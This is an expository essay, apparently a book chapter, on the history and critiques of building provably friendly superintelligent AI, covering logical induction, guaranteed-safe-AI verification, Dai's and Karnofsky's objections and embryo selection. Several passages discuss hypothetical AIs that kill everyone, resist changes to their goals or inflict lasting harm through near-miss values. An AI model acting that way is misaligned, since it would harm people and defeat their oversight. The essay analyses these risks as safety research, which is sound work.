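Another approach was to stop requiring certainty. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It concerns Alfred Tarski's proof, related to Löb's theorem, that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. They replaced truth with probability. Under their principle, if a system gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range.

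A paradoxical sentence shows how this works. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 1/2".

- If the probability of G is below 1/2, the system is certain that it is. That makes it certain of G, so the probability is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If the probability is above 1/2, the system is certain of that too, so it gives G a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction.

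The only value left is exactly 1/2. The system has arbitrarily precise but never exact information about its own probability, so it can't rule out a value slightly below 1/2, and the paradox doesn't arise.

MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes how Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but it doesn't give a way to compute them, so nobody could build an AI on it directly.

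Writing software for self-trust was slow as well. In 2016 comments published by Open Philanthropy, MIRI described difficulties with HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, in a small project that was trying to add reflection to it. The project's aims included finding out what problems arise when such an idea has to be written as code, and getting the people who build theorem provers interested in systems that change themselves.

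The most substantial remedy came from the broader question of how to be uncertain about mathematics at all. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't computed the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

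Their solution treats probabilities as prices:

- A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner's probability on day n is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share on day n.
- In the background, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.
- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at each day's prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.
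- A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit, so long as the trader's strategy runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition, and many other good properties follow from it. For instance, the price of any sentence must eventually settle. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

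A theorem in *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the same work, comes closest to supplying what the parent at the dam was missing. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ, given that it will later put φ above 95%, is at least 95%, even if it now considers φ unlikely. This lets it go from "I will be convinced" to "it is so", with high probability in place of proof. But the inductor doesn't always adopt its future probabilities. Given that its future probability for a sentence like G will be exactly 1/2, it assigns G a very low probability. This is correct, because G claims that the future probability is below 1/2.

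But the guarantee holds only in the long run. The definition allows a trader to make a limited profit, so an inductor can be badly wrong on any finite number of days. The direct strategy is supposed to prevent even one fatal mistake. The program in the proof is also far too slow to use, and it only forms beliefs, whereas an AI has to act. MIRI later gave up on this line of research as a way to make AI safe in time.

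### Proving the right thing

Everything in the last two sections would apply equally to an AI that makes paperclips, because a proof that goals survive self-modification doesn't depend on what the goals are. Yudkowsky agreed in 2012 that choosing the right thing to prove matters more than proving it, and that an AI with most goals that look plausible at first glance would kill everyone, even if somebody proved those goals stable.

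Cryptographers have often proved true theorems about the wrong thing, and MIRI collected some examples. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who can efficiently break his encryption scheme can also efficiently factor large numbers, which most people believe is very hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that breaking the scheme is much easier for an attacker who tricks a user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. Rabin's theorem was correct but did not cover that attacker. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by using the error messages returned after his failed attempts.

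"Secure" is a fairly simple idea compared with "friendly". The 2013 piece concedes that specifying friendliness requires a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought human values were extremely complicated in ways people cannot see by introspection, so an AI might have to learn them by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains.

An AI that learned today's values perfectly could still preserve our moral mistakes. An AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, and people two centuries from now may think as badly of some present view as we do of slavery. Letting the AI's values drift wouldn't solve this, because most random changes would make them worse.

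Yudkowsky tried to get round this with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines the target indirectly, as whatever people would want on longer reflection. The 2010 paper lists the conditions: people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider many more moral arguments, and be able to reflect on and change themselves as it can. This resembles John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

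In the 2004 proposal, "coherent" means that the AI handles disagreement by working out where people's extrapolated wishes agree and acting on the wishes they share. Stopping the AI from steering the world into a particular future should take less agreement than making it do so.

Defining friendliness as what we would want if we knew more appeals to anyone who wants a proof, because the programmers only have to define the question, not know what is right, and a mistake in their own moral views need not end up in the AI. But the definition still has to be correct. Someone has to state in mathematical terms what a person is, what counts as the same person knowing more, and when two wishes agree. The order in which an extrapolated person hears the arguments may also affect what that person ends up wanting. If so, "what we would want" has several answers, and the definition has to choose among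 them.

A reader raised further objections in the comments on *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*. The main worry was that human desires won't converge however much people learn. Simple voting puzzles show what could go wrong. Suppose that after all the extrapolation, humanity falls into three equal groups that rank three futures as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
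|---|---|---|---|
| First third | X | Y | Z |
| Second third | Y | Z | X |
| Last third | Z | X | Y |

If two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, an AI that follows majorities will keep cycling through the three options, and one that waits for near-unanimity will do nothing. The reader could accept that, so long as the AI reports failure and lets people start again with individuals or smaller groups. But the specification then has to define failure correctly. The reader also wondered whether two friendly AIs from different groups would merge, cooperate or fight.

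Earlier in the exchange, this reader had thought the idea worked only for one person at a time. The reader expected that once individuals could rearrange matter on a huge scale, somebody would have to decide who owns the sun's energy and whether people may make unlimited copies of themselves. The reader did not trust an AI to extrapolate a fair political system, because people would learn too late whether it had enough information. Somebody else replied that the extrapolation has to include everyone, but admitted that conflicting desires remain a hard case. The reader then went back to Yudkowsky's proposal, found that it discussed most of these complaints, and was left with the worry about convergence.

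The idea may still work, and it may be much better than a list of rules. But the programmers would have no theorem proving that they had defined it correctly, because a correct definition has to match what people really want, and nobody has yet expressed that mathematically.

### The mathematical model and the physical world

Even when a statement and its proof are both correct, they describe an abstract machine. Real computers also draw power and give off radiation, which security proofs usually leave out. MIRI noted that attackers have sometimes broken encryption by analysing a computer's power use or radiation.

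Yudkowsky's version of the project limited this problem by making claims mostly about code. Later versions are more ambitious. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people have to build safety into the physical, digital and social infrastructure around the AI as well as into the AI itself. They also think researchers have been too quick to accept neural networks as black boxes. Studying the inside of a network could uncover what it has learned, and people could then distil that into formal representations that can be reasoned about.

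In their scheme, the AI would have to prove that whatever it is about to run obeys the rules, and the hardware would not run anything without such a proof. A proof may take enormous intelligence to find but very little to check, so people can rely on a small, simple checker without trusting the AI. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The design also mostly avoids the Löbian obstacle because the checker stays fixed.

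*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and many co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the approach a general form with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof can be probabilistic, for instance showing that the chance of violating the specification is below some figure.

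The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of harm is at most ε, and suppose the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than δ. Then the real chance of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, this bound is about 1%, and lowering ε to one in a trillion barely changes it. Keeping δ small is harder with a capable AI, because it will consider plans that nobody has tried, and a search for the plan that looks best in the model tends to select plans that the model is too optimistic about.

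Proponents know that they need very good models. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the reasoning for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. One of the founding beliefs ARIA published is that people will eventually be able to build robust, human-auditable models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin ...". Engineers can model a dam well, but nobody has a comparable model of a city, let alone of everything people care about.

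*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses its criticism on the kind of proof that advocates of guaranteed safety mostly want, one that in effect guarantees a failure rate of zero for complex AI in the physical world. When engineers put figures on how a real system will behave, everyone treats those figures as estimates. The paper's example is a DNA synthesis machine. An estimate that the machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. The estimate is also little comfort, since at that rate a hundred independent runs would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous pathogen.

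A comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that "safe" can mean either that a program withstands attack or that it is no threat to anything else. The commenter thinks the first is not so difficult to prove, but that proving the second requires first writing down every way the program's actions could affect the rest of the world. In the commenter's example, a series of perfectly normal requests sets off a flaw in somebody's database. A proof that rules out this attack would need to cover the flaw before anyone has found it.

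Defenders of proof answer that the alternatives are worse. Testers can find some weaknesses by attacking their own system, but this can't show that none remain, and an AI cleverer than the testers may find the rest. Each side can also check a proof for itself, without relying on an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on what is being proved. A proof that a program cannot write outside its own memory concerns an artificial system that people designed to be predictable, so the model can be very nearly exact. Proving that a DNA sequence will not hurt anyone requires a model of the human body, which is harder to make accurate. The critique is strong against guarantees of the second kind, which are the ones we would need before trusting a superintelligence to act freely.

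### What better theorem-proving changes

ARIA still backs the idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the thinking in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, and in August 2026 the agency moved the research area that Dalrymple had defined into a broader one named Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the founding beliefs still hold, that the area keeps its full remit for future programmes and seed funding, and that the change affected no active funding. This is evidence of the agency's commitment, but it doesn't show whether the world models are getting good enough.

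The clearest progress has been in finding and checking proofs. In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could make provably correct changes to its own code if it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He admitted that this might be as hard as building a complete AI. As of late 2026, AI systems produce research-level mathematics, including proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. AI is also becoming able to choose a proof's intermediate results, the part of chip verification that once needed people.

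Checking proofs by machine also helps catch mathematicians' mistakes, which none of the earlier examples covered. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that proofs have turned out wrong often enough to limit how confident anyone can be in a conclusion that rests on them. In an example MIRI gives, Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature in 2007 with a proof of its security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. A machine check would very probably have caught it, though the checker can have bugs too.

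Better theorem-proving makes it easier to prove a given statement, though Löb's theorem still limits what a theory can prove, however skilled the prover is. A better prover does little to improve the specification or the world model. It would let the AI at the dam verify more complicated plans for the gates. But if the AI's model omits a crack in the foundations, or its definition of safety omits the town downstream, it will also verify unsafe plans more quickly.

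Using AI to write the proofs could also make the specification worse, because people will be tempted to let it translate their requirements into formal language as well. Someone then has to judge whether the translation means what they wanted, and a proof checker can't help with that.

Methods of proof are also useful for programs much simpler than a superintelligence. In 2012, a commenter on *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* argued that "provably" was the important half of "provably friendly", because better methods of proof would give people more reliable control over whatever they build, and because nobody could start on the friendly half without knowing how the proving would work. The commenter's examples of more achievable goals were proofs that a program is free of buffer overruns and SQL injections, two common kinds of security hole.

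## The case against trying to build it directly

The best-known critics of the direct strategy agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence was dangerous, but they thought his plan was a likely way to cause the disaster he wanted to prevent. Dai and Karnofsky made most of their arguments between 2011 and 2013, and those arguments depend heavily on how hard it is to make an AI friendly. In 2025 Dai added several arguments that do not depend heavily on this difficulty.

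### Two thresholds

In 2011 Dai thought that present humans had a low chance of building a friendly AI, even with unlimited money. He admitted that this was mostly intuition, but he partly explained it by arguing that people need some minimum intelligence to have a realistic chance of building a friendly AI, and some minimum to build a superintelligence of any kind. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly one, and he thought it would be surprising if a friendly one took no more intelligence than that.

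Let u be the ability needed to build any superintelligence, f the ability needed to build a friendly one, and h the ability of present humans. A friendly superintelligence is still a superintelligence, so f can't be lower than u. Dai assumes that h is at best slightly above u, so present humans can succeed only if f lies in the narrow gap between u and h. Suppose that gap is one unit wide and friendliness takes between zero and ten extra units, with every amount equally likely. Then the chance that present humans are able enough is 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small margin is a reason for pessimism even without knowing how the AI will work.

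Making a superintelligence friendly may take much more ability than just building one. General intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it works, so people might build a superintelligence by trial and error on large computers. But they can't use trial and error to make it friendly if the first serious mistake kills them.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people are "barely" able to build a general AI. Nobody had built anything close to one in 2011, but that is consistent both with people being barely able to do it and with their being easily able to do it after another twenty years of accumulated work. Nobody in 1850 could build an aeroplane, and the people who built one half a century later had much the same brains. What a field can achieve also depends on its textbooks, its tools and how many people work in it, so h can rise a long way without anybody becoming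 more intelligent.

But this helps the direct strategy only if people wait. As h rises, it passes u before f, and between those two points people can build a superintelligence but not a friendly one.

### Why the middle is the most dangerous

Dai treated accidents as a separate reason for caution. A group trying to build a friendly AI may build an unfriendly one, or contribute to somebody else's. He thought it safe to assume that this risk first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases.

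The curve comes from multiplying two probabilities. Let B be the chance that the builders get a superintelligence working at all, and F the chance that it is friendly if it works. The chance of an accident is then B(1 − F). Both B and F rise with the builders' ability, but if Dai is right about the thresholds, B rises first. With some invented figures:

| Builders' ability | Chance it works (B) | Chance it is friendly if it works (F) | Accident | Success |
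|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Low | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Middling | 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| High | 99% | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| Very high | 100% | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The most dangerous builders are those with enough skill to make an AI run but not enough to make it good. Incompetent builders are harmless because nothing they make works, and extremely able builders are fairly safe because they know what they are doing.

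Helping a careful group can therefore make an accident more likely. If donors and recruits move the group from the second row to the third, its chance of success rises from 0.4% to 9%, but its chance of an accident rises from 20% to 81%. Dai prefers making people more intelligent first, which could lead to the same problem if those people start building before they are intelligent enough.

The best reply is that builders don't have to switch on what they have designed, which is why Yudkowsky and Shulman consider a team's willingness to stop so important. If a team recognises and drops a share d of its unfriendly designs, the risk of an accident falls to B(1 − F)(1 − d). If d is 90%, the risk in the middle row drops from 81% to about 8%.

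That would be a large improvement, but recognising a bad design takes much of the same understanding as producing a good one. So d is likely to be low for the teams that most need it to be high. An AI might also become dangerous during development, before anyone decides to launch it.

### Karnofsky's 90%

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky considered a scenario highly favorable to the builders. The Institute had designed a superintelligent AI and had a formal argument, which it believed to be airtight, that the AI's utility function was friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Karnofsky estimated a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would still lead to an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

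He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but quoted a comment in which Dai drew on the history of mistaken security proofs in cryptography. Dai expected that proofs of friendliness would be harder to get right and that researchers would not have decades to improve their methods.

Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger. The programmers might fail to capture the values they had in mind, or they might capture them perfectly and find that the values themselves led to catastrophe. The goal might also be right but the AI's model of the world wrong, in a way nobody notices until the AI has already changed the world a great deal. He expected there were other kinds of failure he hadn't thought of.

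His underlying reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go. Launching the AI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without experimenting first.

The figure is not outlandish if many things have to go right. If the team must meet 22 independent requirements and has a 90% chance of meeting each, it meets them all about 10% of the time. But if each chance is 99%, the team succeeds about 80% of the time. Karnofsky's estimate therefore depends on how reliable a hundred excellent reviewers would be on a problem like this, and nobody had data on that.

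In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed that friendliness was very hard and added problems of his own, rather than trying to defend the reviewers. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revises its basic picture of what the world is made of. He came close to conceding Dai's threshold argument by saying that the smartest and most careful researchers humanity can produce might not be smart enough. The idea of a friendly AI might also be incoherent. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but there is no comparable proof that anything can stably steer the world according to a fixed set of preferences.

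Still, Muehlhauser thought that not trying was "even worse, because then you almost certainly get uFAI" (unfriendly AI). He thought Karnofsky's objection showed only that friendliness theory could at best reduce the risk, as the Institute had already been saying. Karnofsky needed a better option to show that the Institute was making a mistake, and he thought he had one in AI that works out and displays possible actions without carrying them out.

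Muehlhauser was right that a poor chance is better than none. But "trying" can mean doing the research or switching on the resulting AI, and Karnofsky's 90% chance of a bad outcome was for switching it on. A team that accepts his figure should keep its AI off as long as any alternative has a better than 10% chance of ending well, and one alternative is to spend another year looking for mistakes. Muehlhauser's answer justifies a launch only when somebody else is about to launch something worse. It also depends on a failed attempt at a friendly AI being no worse than any other unfriendly AI.

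### Near misses

An AI can have goals that are close to human values but wrong in some respect, and such a near miss might be worse than an AI that is indifferent to people. In the 2012 discussion under the game developer's draft about the space of AI designs, one participant put the argument roughly like this:

1. As AI designs approach friendliness, they become potentially much worse for humanity than random AIs that just kill everyone.
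2. People make coding errors, small conceptual errors and bad last-minute decisions under stress. Even if they believe their design is good, they will almost certainly build either an ordinary unfriendly AI or a monstrous near miss.
3. It is therefore not obvious that working towards a friendly AI helps humanity.

The first step is that an AI with nearly the right goal could be worse for people than one with a completely wrong goal, even though being nearly right is usually better. A paperclip maker that has killed people for their atoms can't do anything more to them. But an AI that is meant to look after people has a reason to keep them alive, and if it misunderstands how to do that, they may have to live with its mistake indefinitely. The game developer pointed out that if an AI's only goal is to help humans and that goal has a bug, its only goal is to meddle with humans.

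The most extreme example is a sign error. Suppose an AI calculates how well people's lives are going and chooses actions that make the result as high as possible. If somebody types a minus sign in the wrong place, the AI will make the result as low as possible. All the work done to measure people's wellbeing accurately now makes the AI better at hurting them. A similar mistake in the code of an AI built to make paperclips would leave people no worse off than they would have been without the mistake.

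A reader who thought friendly AI was a long shot, but still the best option, objected to an earlier version of the second step. The reader argued that people are too unreliable to be almost certain of getting that close to a friendly design, and are far more likely to build "one of the AIs that just kill us". The reader put the chance of a result worse than extinction well below 50%. But the reader also wanted people to think more about designs near a friendly one, complained that such discussion was suppressed, and suggested that an AI that is friendly by the standards of certain groups might be one such design.

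Near misses could be bad enough to matter even if they are rare. Count a friendly future as 1, extinction as 0 and a near miss as −L. Suppose an attempt raises the chance of a friendly future by 5 percentage points and the chance of a near miss by 0.5 points, and lowers the chance of extinction by 5.5 points. The attempt is then worth making only if L is below 10. Nobody has a good way to estimate L, and people disagree widely about how much suffering would outweigh a good future.

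In about 2013, Muehlhauser asked Dai whether he wouldn't rather have an AI with 120 points of friendliness effort put into it than one with 40. Dai said that wasn't clear, since an AI that maximises suffering is closer in design to a friendly AI than a paperclip maximiser is. Muehlhauser agreed, because an earlier discussion had already persuaded him. He said people needed to know how much an attempt at friendly AI raises the chance of an "evil" one, and how much extra risk they should accept. He expected friendliness research to help most with estimating the extra risk, and he didn't think even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence pointed to a good chance of an evil AI.

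Dai suggested a different kind of research, which would start from the assumption that people may have to use a not-quite-friendly AI to prevent something worse. Such research would presumably put more weight on making mistakes harmless.

MIRI's work on stable goals could make small errors in an AI's goals more harmful. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection pointed out that an AI built to be friendly is more likely to keep its goals fixed and resist outside pressure. This is good if the goals are right, but if they are slightly wrong, a messier AI's goals might at least change.

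A better reply than saying near misses are rare is that other projects can produce them too. In the 2012 discussion, one participant pointed out that nobody is trying to build a random AI, and that whatever people build will probably have some representation of humans and a tendency to interact with them. This seems even more plausible now that AI companies train their systems on human writing and then train them to be helpful. If so, careless projects risk near misses as well as extinction, though we still don't know whether careful or careless projects are more likely to get close enough to friendliness to produce a near miss.

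### A philosophical problem does not scale

Shortly before Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Dai objected to a term that Bostrom and Christiano had begun to use, the "AI control problem". He argued that a person with perfect control of an AI could still do terrible things with it, since most people are not very altruistic or rational. He also disliked the comparison with engineering problems such as aircraft flight control, because it suggested that people could solve the problem by gradually improving their initial controls. He thought most of the difficulty was philosophical, and he worried that the word "control" would make people overestimate how much extra money and staff could help.

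Engineers can often split a project among teams and test each part. Questions such as what consciousness is, how a rational agent should decide, or what makes an outcome good are harder to divide up, because the answer to one may change what the others mean. There is also no test of the answers that everyone accepts. Hiring a thousand more philosophers would probably produce more positions, and they might take decades to agree on which one was right.

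Dai's correspondent, who had given a talk on the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended the term partly because "Friendliness just sounds silly" and partly because the term separated the new problems that AI creates from the old problem of not knowing what to do with society in the long run. Another participant doubted that this separation was wise, since people can tolerate not knowing what kind of society they want only until a new technology threatens to lock one in permanently.

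The correspondent's more important reply was that AI could do the work. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build a general AI in under fifty years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman, but ran 1,200 times faster than humans, should need less than a month. At that speed, each AI would get a hundred years of thinking time in a month.

Dai answered that an AI can be very good at achieving goals and still be unable to do philosophy. The correspondent suggested having AIs predict what human philosophers would conclude. Dai thought an AI that could do this by general intelligence alone would probably already be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and so highly dangerous. The correspondent then described smaller tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or guessing which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful.

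These tasks are safer, but they leave much of the philosophy to people, who can't work 1,200 times faster. If a fifth of a fifty-year project is philosophy that only humans can do, the project takes at least ten years however fast the machines are. To finish in a month, the humans would have to fit their share into 1/600 of the original time. The correspondent proposed chaining many small tasks together and having AIs check one another, with people doing random checks. Dai thought this left far too little human oversight for such an important problem. He also expected AIs of this kind to be better at making AI more capable than at making it friendly.

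AI systems can now find machine-checkable proofs, but there is nothing like a proof checker for answers about consciousness or ethics. An AI trained to produce answers that philosophers approve of may only learn to be persuasive.

In their 2013 exchange, Muehlhauser gave Dai a different answer, that people do philosophy best from within a science. He argued that someone working on a technical problem notices complications that a philosopher thinking about it from a distance will miss. MIRI's later work on logical uncertainty is a good example, since it turned a question that sounds purely philosophical into definitions and theorems.

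That example supports Muehlhauser's view of how to make progress but does little to show that a small team could finish in time. He thought friendly AI would probably take enormous resources, including far more thorough checking of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments manage. He thought a nonprofit had a "pretty slim" chance of building one before the rest of the world built a general AI.

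### Objections that survive an easy alignment problem

All these arguments weaken if making an AI friendly is easier than the critics expected. In December 2025, Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan of around 2013 would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He had been arguing against the plan since 2004.

MIRI gave up its plan to build a Friendly AI mainly because of evidence that the technical problem was too hard. A defender of the plan can say that nobody could have known this without trying. Dai wanted to show that people had good enough reasons to reject the plan before they had that evidence. He also wanted today's critics of AI companies to stop relying only on technical difficulty, because a critic whose only objection is that alignment is hard has no answer to a company that claims to have solved it.

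One of Dai's reasons was that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. "Rolling their own" comes from computer security, where experts warn programmers not to invent their own encryption. Dai thought Yudkowsky was too confident in his metaethics and, to a lesser extent, in his ideas about decision theory. Even without that overconfidence, Dai thought it was a bad plan to work on such questions against a deadline and then put the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers think those answers are wrong.

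Extrapolating humanity's wishes does not avoid this, because the programmers still have to decide that an AI should pursue what people would want on reflection, and many philosophers would dispute that.

One reader asked what Dai would say to somebody who thinks academic philosophy is too broken for its majority opinion to count. The reader also gave much of the answer, which is that other people being wrong doesn't make you right. Someone can reasonably reject the consensus of philosophers and still have no good reason to stake the world on a replacement.

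Dai's next reason was that a small team has little chance of finding every illegible problem in time. He uses this term for safety problems that decision-makers can't recognise as unsolved. Even if alignment is easy and there are no hidden problems, he argued, the team can't be confident enough of this to justify launching. The plan is therefore pointless if the team is cautious, because it will never launch, and launching anyway would be reckless.

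Suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its design has a fatal flaw, and its checks would catch 90% of such flaws. If the checks find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. If the checks would catch 99% of flaws, it falls to about 1%. To get the risk down to one in a million, the checks must miss only about one fatal flaw in a million. The team also has to know how good its checks are, and it can't learn that from problems it has never recognised.

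A participant in the discussion replied that the team could try to solve the problem without being overconfident, use the solution if it found one, and otherwise build nothing. If the team really had a solution, had "triple quadruple checked everything" and had settled governance by a sane and moral process, he would want it to go ahead. Dai didn't believe a small team working fast and in secret could check anything that well. Years of public review had not always been enough in cryptography, which is a much simpler problem.

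The participant thought this argument would also imply that experts can't build secure systems, when they do build some that are probably quite secure against certain kinds of attack. Dai said he would be more comfortable, though still worried about unknown problems, if thousands of world-class researchers examined the AI design for years or decades. He modeled this on the open process that the US standards agency NIST uses to choose encryption methods.

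Dai's argument is the stronger one about launching, since secrecy excludes most of the people who might find a mistake. But "pointless" is too harsh, because a team that never launches can still publish research that other people use, although it is then no longer carrying out the direct strategy.

His remaining reasons were mostly about other people. If the plan succeeded technically, a small group would have the power to change or destroy the world. In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser had wondered whether any humans would be altruistic enough to build a friendly AI rather than one that would make them "king of the universe". Most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted MIRI or a similar group with such a project, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.

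Dai compared this with the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. He also argued that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join a race.

### Whether any other project would be better

The commenter who defended the plan as the least bad available pointed out that Dai's reasons, apart from the claim about the race, apply to any project that builds a superintelligence, even one that governments run together. He saw basically no hope of avoiding these problems, because superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing power and people are already developing the ideas.

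This is a good reply to anyone who wants a government or a company to build the AI instead, but the problems don't apply equally to every project. A project with real public support doesn't impose a risk on people without their consent, and a large open project is more likely than a small secret one to find illegible problems. The problems of metaethics and power are harder to escape, because every builder has to give the AI some goal and somebody has to be in charge when it launches.

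The reply is also much weaker if people can delay superintelligence for long enough, as Dai had wanted since 2011. His reasons are therefore strongest as objections to anyone building a superintelligence soon, including the companies now trying to.

A more limited AI, built to carry out a pivotal act, would avoid some of the metaethics because it wouldn't have to decide the whole future. Dai said he would press that objection less against such a plan, though the AI would still depend on philosophical ideas such as decision theory. His main complaint about this later plan was that nobody had a good task for the AI. If it burned all the world's GPUs, for example, everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume.

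The participant who wanted a well-checked plan to go ahead still thought concentrated power and lack of trust were very serious concerns. Depending on the circumstances, he might tell the builders to proceed anyway. This surprised Dai, because the participant had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The participant explained that he thought nobody should build a general AI, but that if somebody was going to do it regardless, it might be right for people who really knew how to align one to build it first.

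Dai would not endorse even that. People tend to see themselves as good and careful and their rivals as evil or reckless, so many will think they are the exception. If ten teams each believe they are the most careful, at least nine are wrong, but all ten have the same reason to build.

Dai considered Yudkowsky an example of such overconfidence. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had claimed to have solved metaethics and had said he wouldn't "flinch from" trying to solve all the philosophical problems of friendly AI by himself. Dai had asked at the time how Yudkowsky's colleagues would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai also thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

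The participant agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident but thought Dai was reading too much into Yudkowsky's choice of work. He argued that a person can seriously pursue only one or two plans, and said that he himself was working almost entirely on projects that would take decades to pay off, though he was not at all sure there were decades left. This is a fair defence of researching a long shot but a weaker defence of intending to launch the result, because failed research mostly harms the people doing it, while a failed launch could kill everyone else too.

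## Making people more intelligent before building AI

In his 2011 post, Dai proposed leaving friendly AI to people more capable than anyone alive. He suggested investing in ways to produce more geniuses at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more, and thought cloning or embryo selection could do it. Other people could try to delay all significant AI work until those children had grown up and become friendly AI researchers. He also considered drugs and brain surgery for adults, and running human brains as software and improving them in that form.

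Dai thought that building a friendly AI takes more ability than building a superintelligence alone, so if it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in trying before such people exist. He also thought that making people more intelligent first would fail less badly. If enhanced people or emulations caused a disaster, he expected human values to be more likely to keep at least some influence on the future, whereas an AI accident might leave nothing that anyone values. That is a good reason to prefer a flawed human to an AI that makes paperclips. But a cruel person with enormous power might want to keep victims alive, so the worst failures of this strategy could resemble the near misses that critics feared from friendly AI.

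By 2024 Yudkowsky had come to the same view. He and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI for years, believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They wanted to enhance people first, for instance by uploading them, and have the enhanced people work on alignment. Like Dai's plan, theirs needs a long delay in AI development.

### Embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can remove a few cells from each embryo for testing. Clinics already test embryos this way to avoid some inherited diseases. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so a laboratory adds up the estimated effects of an embryo's variants to get its polygenic score. Parents who want to select for intelligence then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

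The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

gain = m × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here m is how many standard deviations the best of a group of random draws from a normal curve lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because only about half of the genetic variation lies between siblings.

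Shulman and Bostrom (2014) did the best-known calculation of the gains from embryo selection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, which Shulman worked on while he was a research fellow at MIRI. They assumed that one couple's embryos differ in IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that their simulation gave an average gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. The same assumption gives 4.2 points for the best of two and 18.8 for the best of a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about seven points.

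In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 corresponds to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. Less accurate scores give smaller gains:

| Variation in IQ that the score predicts | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 18% | 2.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
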